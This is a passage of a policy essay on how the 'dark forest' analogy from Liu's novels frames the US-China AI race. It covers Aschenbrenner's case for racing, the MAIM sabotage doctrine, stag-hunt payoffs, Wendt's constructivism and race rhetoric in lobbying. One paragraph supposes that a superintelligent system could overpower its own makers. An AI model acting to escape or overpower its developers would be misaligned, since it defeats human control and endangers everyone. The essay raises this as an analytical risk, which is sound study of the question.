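A defender of the analogy can accept all this and reply that talking does not remove the reasons for distrust. The Lowy Institute writer who compared China's leaders to the Trisolarans argues that neither country can reassure the other. Chinese leaders fear that America wants to bring down their political system. Even if Washington promised not to try, American campaigners and private organisations would support an uprising given the chance, and much of the public would approve. China says it does not seek to dominate others, but its leaders deliberate in secret. The writer thinks China could dispel American doubts only by letting Washington wiretap its leaders or by carrying out unprecedented political reforms.

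The analogy is a good explanation of why distrust lasts, but it requires near certainty for reassurance. Peace requires much less certainty when an attack would hurt the attacker and is likely to fail. Costly signals can reassure a rival without revealing everything a government thinks, and a country can also judge its rival by what the rival builds.

The more serious challenge is that AI could remove the protection of retaliation. In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. In the Gulf War, a technological lead of 20 to 30 years allowed the American-led coalition to defeat the world's fourth-largest army in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence, or perhaps even a few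 months, could be just as decisive. Such a lead might even defeat nuclear deterrence, because better sensors could find submarines, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage missiles, and automated factories could build thousands of interceptors for each remaining missile.

This is a version of Liu's technological explosion that could apply on Earth. Aschenbrenner concludes that the United States and its allies must get there first, and that a comfortable lead would also give them time to make the technology safe. He thinks an arms control treaty is unlikely to last because either side could break out of it and win.

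A second essay from the Lowy Institute reaches a bleaker conclusion from similar premises. Its writer describes a "suicide region" in which both governments know that advanced AI is unsafe but fear defeat more than catastrophe. Each therefore has a reason to "preempt" the other, meaning to release an unfinished system first, not to attack. The writer thinks it rational to ignore the risk of extinction because everyone shares it, while only the winner gets the prize. This reasoning is mistaken because a shared risk still falls on the country that takes it. If releasing a system carries a 50% chance of ruin, a government that considers defeat as bad as ruin should release it only if it thinks waiting is more than 50% likely to end in one or the other.

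### Sabotage as a way to slow the race

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect rivals to act before anyone gains such a lead. They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. A country that saw a rival racing towards superintelligence would sabotage the project, first through cyberattacks and then, if necessary, by bombing data centres or power supplies. Fear of sabotage would discourage everyone from racing.

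In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney supposes that the United States leads China and breaks this forecast into three claims. The first is that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, which Delaney considers 70% likely. The second is that, if so, China will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (60%). The third is that the United States will then back down rather than risk a world war (60%). Multiplying the three gives the forecast a probability of about 25%.

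Delaney finds good arguments on both sides of each claim. China has strong reasons to watch American AI closely, but many influential people there doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. Even a superintelligence might miss dozens of warheads, because nuclear command systems can be isolated from outside networks. China might also decide not to attack because it fears escalation or expects to catch up by stealing models. No obvious line separates ordinary progress from a dangerous race, although gradual escalation could show where China draws one. The United States might also move its data centres underground and continue developing AI.

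The remaining 75% is not all peaceful. On Delaney's numbers, there is a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China's attacks delay American AI and the United States does not back down. MAIM is therefore risky even if its logic is sound.

MAIM is the closest of these proposals to a first strike, but unlike in Liu's version, the attacker destroys only a project, not the country, and can start small and stop when the other side negotiates. MAIM also works better when rivals can see each other, whereas letting a rival watch would be fatal in a dark forest. Delaney notes that people who favour MAIM might want American AI companies not to adopt the strongest possible security, so that China could monitor their progress.

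### Why the assumptions behind racing also favour restraint

Katzke and Futerman accept the assumptions behind Aschenbrenner's argument to show that they undermine it. They assume that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care above all about survival. Under these assumptions, they argue, a race creates three dangers.

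The first is war. If an American project threatened to make China's nuclear weapons useless, China would have a reason to attack the project before it was finished, perhaps with cyber or conventional weapons to try to keep the conflict small. The United States could avoid this if China did not understand the stakes, but then there would be no race to win. It could try to keep the project secret, which is hard at that scale. Or China might hold off because it expected to win, but only if the race were so close that nobody had time for safety. Spying doesn't solve the problem either, because America would lose its lead if China could steal the technology, and China would have more reason to attack if it couldn't.

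The second danger is that the country loses control of its own system. A system that could overpower every army could also overpower its makers, and the sudden leap needed for a decisive lead would leave them little time to learn to control it. The third danger is that whoever controlled the system would gain the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, so an American victory could end the democracy it was supposed to protect.

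These dangers turn the game into what Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt. The first number in each cell of the table is the American payoff.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| US races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

(The table in the paper, read in the usual way, gives the 2 to the country that holds back while the other races. Restraint would then always be best and there would be no dilemma, so this version follows the written description.)

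With these payoffs, a country does better by holding back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will hold back too. Katzke and Futerman conclude that a treaty would not need perfect verification.

That conclusion depends heavily on scoring the outcome of being the only one to hold back as 0. If it were −100, a country would need to be about 93% sure that its rival would hold back too. Aschenbrenner and the second Lowy writer believe that falling behind would be about that bad, and Katzke and Futerman themselves treat being at a rival's mercy as a worst case. Their argument works best if a race is nearly as disastrous for everyone as losing one.

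They give an example in which racing is rational. In it, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, and that if it holds back there is a 20% chance that China will build it. If both outcomes are equally bad, the United States should race. But if verification can bring the chance that China goes ahead below 10%, restraint becomes the better choice.

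It is uncertain whether inspectors could manage that. Arms control is hardest when a weapon looks like civilian technology and inspections would expose other military secrets. Katzke and Futerman admit that this rules out a treaty on AI in general, but they think a superintelligence project would stand out by its size. But companies also build huge data centres for ordinary customers, so size alone may not be enough to identify one. Katzke and Futerman also acknowledge that better algorithms or training spread over many sites could make a project easier to hide.

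Katja Grace, who writes for the research group AI Impacts, questions whether a country would want to win an AI race at all. In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) distinguishes between people who are racing and a situation that rewards racing. Chess champions may play hard, but if the prizes are for checkers, they are not in a chess tournament. Similarly, companies and governments may be hurrying to build AI even if hurrying is not in their interest. People use the supposed race to justify imposing risks on others and to dismiss attempts at coordination, and both arguments require the incentives to be real.

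Grace compares the situation to several cities, each dragging a wooden horse through its gates before its enemies can drag in theirs. The horses may contain treasure or hostile soldiers. Grace leaves open which, so the comparison does not prove that speed is a mistake. But if the horses contain soldiers, the city that pulls in the biggest one first only hurries its own defeat, and seeing its neighbours pull in theirs is no reason to pull harder.

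## The charge that the analogy is self-fulfilling and serves hawkish policy

Critics make two separate charges. The first is that governments that expect a dark forest will arm, hide and provoke each other until they create one. The second is that people use the analogy to promote policies they already want, such as looser regulation or bigger military budgets. Either charge can be true without the other, since a lobbyist can use the analogy without any government acting on it, and an official with nothing to gain can start an escalation by sincerely believing it. Most of these critics attack the arms race framing, but Chenchen Zhang writes about how Chinese readers use Liu's novels.

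### How fear of a rival can confirm itself

Suppose American officials become convinced that China will use advanced AI to cripple the United States as soon as it can. They restrict exports, make research secret and hurry AI into the armed forces. Chinese officials see these steps but not the fear behind them, so they respond with more secrecy and military programmes of their own. American officials then take the response as proof that they were right. Their mistake is now hard to notice because China really has become more dangerous.

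Some observers think parts of this are already happening. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which American technology controls lead a cornered China to look for leverage, possibly over Taiwan. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence now, but think it may feel compelled to if the race narrative takes hold. Roff had also warned in *The Frame Problem* that military language could escalate the rivalry.

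Whether the belief can fulfil itself depends on the game. In a prisoner's dilemma, attacking pays more whatever the other side does, so talk about the rival's intentions changes nothing. In a stag hunt, such talk can decide the outcome. With the payoffs Katzke and Futerman chose, alarmist talk would have to destroy nearly all trust to start a race. But if being the only one to hold back is scored at −100, lowering a country's trust in its rival from 95% to 90% is enough. Dark forest talk affects both the trust and the score, because it makes the rival look hostile and losing look fatal.

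### Wendt on first contact

The political scientist Alexander Wendt made a general version of this argument 16 years before Liu's novel appeared. Responding to neorealism in *Anarchy is what states make of it*, Wendt (1992) accepted that states compete for security but denied that anarchy alone makes them do so. British missiles did not worry the United States as Soviet ones did, and the difference came from what the countries had learned to expect of each other.

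To show how such expectations form, Wendt imagines two actors who want to survive and are meeting for the first time. One makes a gesture, such as advancing or laying down its arms. The other guesses what the gesture means and responds, and each exchange adds to what they expect of each other. If each keeps doing things that the other finds threatening, they create a security dilemma that did not exist when they met.

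Wendt then considers contact with aliens, and thinks humans would not assume that they were about to be attacked. Humans would be on their guard, but their response would depend on what the aliens did first. If a thousand spaceships arrived and destroyed New York, humans would fight. If one ship arrived and its crew seemed to say "we come in peace", humans would feel somewhat reassured and would probably try to reassure the aliens in return. Attacking at once could make enemies of dangerous aliens.

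Wendt has a good answer to the idea that the mere possibility of an attack justifies a first strike. He points out that society would be impossible if people always acted on the worst possibility and ignored how likely it was. Ou's threshold for striking also supports this point.

However, Wendt's example assumes too much to answer Liu. His aliens are close enough to talk to, and humans survive the first gesture and can interpret it. In Liu's universe the first gesture may be a strike that nobody sees coming, and a hostile crew could also say that it came in peace. Wendt adds that there is no basis for assigning probabilities before the first gesture, but that doesn't favour peace either. In Ou's model, a 50% chance of an attack is enough to justify striking when strikes usually succeed. Wendt's argument fits the United States and China much better, because they have exchanged gestures for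 decades and most of those gestures could be misread without destroying either country.

Wendt also concedes that "one predator will best a hundred pacifists," because in anarchy nothing guarantees their safety. This resembles A. Nobody's claim that a single hunter-killer would force every AI system to strike first, but Wendt's predator only forces others to defend themselves, not to attack everyone they meet. In Wendt's account, a predator may also be so unlikely that nobody needs to arm against it in advance. If one does appear, it will do less damage among states that already see their security as shared, because they can defend the victim together. States that distrust each other will struggle to do so.

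If Wendt is right, giving up the dark forest analogy would not be enough to end a rivalry. A security dilemma is hard to change once both sides are used to it, and changing it takes different behaviour. An incident channel that both governments actually used would probably do more than a change of vocabulary.

### Rivals overestimated in the nuclear era

Governments have armed against threats that turned out to be much smaller than they thought. In *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, Belfield and Ruhl (2022) use two cases from nuclear history to warn about the arms race framing.

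In the late 1950s, leading American experts believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in intercontinental missiles and might use its lead to blackmail the world or strike first. The United States rushed to build its own. In 1961 an American intelligence estimate put the Soviet total at four missiles, all at one site, compared with about forty American ones. The army and navy had doubted the gap, but others sidelined their objections. Belfield and Ruhl argue that the rush hastened today's situation, in which a president has only minutes to respond to a warning of attack.

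The other case is the atomic bomb. Many of the scientists who urged the United States to build it feared that Germany would get there first. In June 1942 Hitler decided against an all-out effort, because his advisers expected a bomb to take three or four years and he needed the resources elsewhere. The American project went ahead and used 0.4% of the country's GDP in 1944. Secrets stolen from the project also helped the Soviet Union build its own bomb sooner.

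Belfield and Ruhl do not think all such efforts are mistaken, and they accept that the scientists were right to act on what they knew in 1942. They think AI makes the problem worse because software is hard to verify and a country can easily fake progress, which might lead rivals to pursue abilities that nobody has. They also argued that the United States was comfortably ahead of China. That claim now looks weaker, because Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models in 2026.

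The two cases show that a mistaken fear can lead a country to arm. They give less support to the rest of the spiral, in which the rival reacts and seems to confirm the fear. Germany never built a bomb in response to the American one. The Soviet Union did build one, but the Americans had started theirs out of fear of Germany. Both cases were also chosen because the fear was wrong, so they can't show how often such fears are wrong.

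### Race talk and safety standards

A prophecy might also fulfil itself without any reaction from the rival. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that the arms race framing may weaken a country's armed forces by leading it to lower its safety standards to stay ahead. They focus on risk thresholds, the levels of risk above which somebody has to act.

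Khlaaf and Myers West draw their historical comparison from Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later developed some of the first methods for analysing the risks of nuclear power. Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the level of everyday risk that people already accept. He thought that experts in a democracy should estimate risks and society should decide which ones to accept. American regulators and elected representatives largely followed this division of labour even during the Cold War. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and some AI safety organisations now do both jobs, and use a supposed race with China to justify putting unreliable systems into military use. An adversary could exploit the flaws in those systems, so the attempt to stay ahead could put the United States at a disadvantage.

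The mechanism is plausible, and it fits Scharre's concern about militaries that skip tests to field a system first. But the effect seems avoidable, since the United States set strict limits for nuclear power even during a real arms race with the Soviet Union. If standards for AI are falling, the race may be one cause, but commercial pressure and the lack of any agreed threshold could also explain it.

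In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) assessed the risks of the race narrative separately from those of an actual race. They recognised that the rhetoric partly reflected real changes, including China's announced goal of global leadership in AI. This makes cause and effect hard to separate, since a government may talk about a race because it is already in one. An experiment could help by giving officials the same intelligence with and without the race language and comparing their recommendations. Belfield and Ruhl argue from history instead, as do Khlaaf and Myers West.

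The most direct evidence about China's reaction is an anecdote. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that a Chinese participant at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai complained about the American AI Action Plan, which opens by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. The participant said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. A spiral would be expected to begin this way, by weakening the people on the other side who favour restraint. But one remark isn't enough to judge how large the effect is. And President Trump, whom Rendall and colleagues quote as proclaiming "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", still agreed to a dialogue on AI with Xi in 2026.

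### Liu's novels in Chinese nationalism

Some people also use the story to support arguments they were already making. Zhang describes a group of Chinese techno-nationalists known online as the "industrial party", who believe that technologically advanced countries always threaten the survival of weaker ones. They use the trilogy to dismiss moral objections as sentimental and dangerous.

Nationalist readers' favourite target is Cheng Xin, a character who succeeds Luo Ji as "Swordholder", the person who controls the threat that keeps the Trisolarans away. The Trisolarans estimate about a 90% chance that Luo Ji would carry out the threat, but only a 10% chance that Cheng Xin would. They attack as soon as she takes over. She does not carry out the threat, for moral reasons, and Earth falls under Trisolaran rule. These readers conclude that compassion destroys civilizations, and they use the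 character to mock feminists, liberals and defenders of minority rights.

They apply the story to foreign policy too. In one popular thread on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, users discuss why humans chose Cheng Xin. The highest-rated answers all cast China as Earth and the United States as Trisolaris. One came from the official account of the Communist Youth League and received more than 80,000 votes. Another, with more than 15,000, mocks people who believed that the Trisolarans were the "conscience of the universe", a dig at Chinese liberals who admire America. According to Zhang, the message is that a country should never take peace for granted and should always put military strength first.

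These answers show that the analogy is popular and that an official organisation has promoted it, but not that it has changed anyone's mind, let alone government policy. Zhang thinks the novels give nationalists new language for beliefs they already hold. This supports the charge that the story is useful to hawks more than the charge that it causes hostility. The essay does not discuss AI.

Zhang also warns against treating any of this as a uniquely Chinese worldview. Neorealism, which has much in common with Liu's cosmic sociology, comes from the United States. Many Chinese critics have attacked the novels for social Darwinism and misogyny. American conservatives use the threat of China against their domestic opponents, much as Chinese nationalists use the threat of the West against feminists and rights activists.

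### The China race in American lobbying

American technology companies tell a similar story about a race with China. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test powerful AI models for safety before releasing them. A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI." The Transformer investigation, which describes this and several other cases, is about race rhetoric, not Liu's novel. It cites a *New Yorker* report that Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. OpenAI's submission for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in support of every proposal,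 including weaker copyright limits on training data.

Others have found the same argument in debates over regulation. Lawfare describes advertisements that promoted a moratorium on state AI laws by saying "we can't let China get the upper hand." Politicians in both parties make similar statements. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Republican senator Ted Cruz ("America has to beat China in the AI race") and Democratic senator Maria Cantwell ("we want to win against China").

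*Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, reviewed 62 publications that used the term "AI cold war" and found the charge of self-interest throughout the critical literature. Critics argued that American technology firms and defence contractors exaggerate the Chinese threat to avoid regulation and win public money. But some thought that the narrative's promoters partly believe it, and others accepted that it rests in part on genuine security concerns. According to one reviewed work, China's central government describes AI as a security matter to mobilise local officials, companies and the public.

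The debate over chip exports shows how flexible the race story is. The Biden administration used it to justify keeping advanced chips from China. Under Trump, the White House adviser David Sacks argued that winning meant having the world run on American technology, and that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to develop its own. Nvidia, which sells the chips, made a similar case. Because the race story can justify both withholding chips and selling them, it looks like a sales pitch, but it is also unlikely to determine what a government does.

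Not everyone who told the story did so out of commercial interest. Transformer traces much of the Biden policy to people and research groups who feared that whichever country built AGI first would dominate permanently. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, funded two of those groups. It is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.

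### Useful stories that may be true

A defence contractor would benefit from warnings about China whether or not they were accurate, so judging whether China is racing requires evidence about China rather than about the contractor's motives.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of the researchers behind the Transformer investigation, considers the evidence weak. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh arguing that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the real race to AGI is mainly between American companies. Transformer reports that China's main AI strategy does not mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through industry. The five-year plan published in March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has also made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, as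 a state project to build AGI would require.

Some evidence points the other way. The heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, have said they want to build AGI, and He and Heeks cite work on the Chinese military's shift towards what it calls "intelligentized warfare". Military competition could therefore be real even if the race to superintelligence is mostly an American idea.

Someone who believes in the dark forest could reply that China would hide such a project. But if they would also treat a visible project as proof of hostility, no evidence could count against the theory. The claim that China is hiding a project is also partly testable, since satellites could probably spot one that large.

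Some people who recommend the novel don't want to act on the dark forest argument. Luke Herrington defends reading it for its insight into deterrence, and the Swordholder episode is a good example. The peace lasts while the Trisolarans believe that Luo Ji would carry out the threat, and ends when Cheng Xin succeeds him and they don't believe that she would. A strategist can learn from this that a threat has to be credible to work. That supports having the ability to retaliate, which gives a country less need to strike first.
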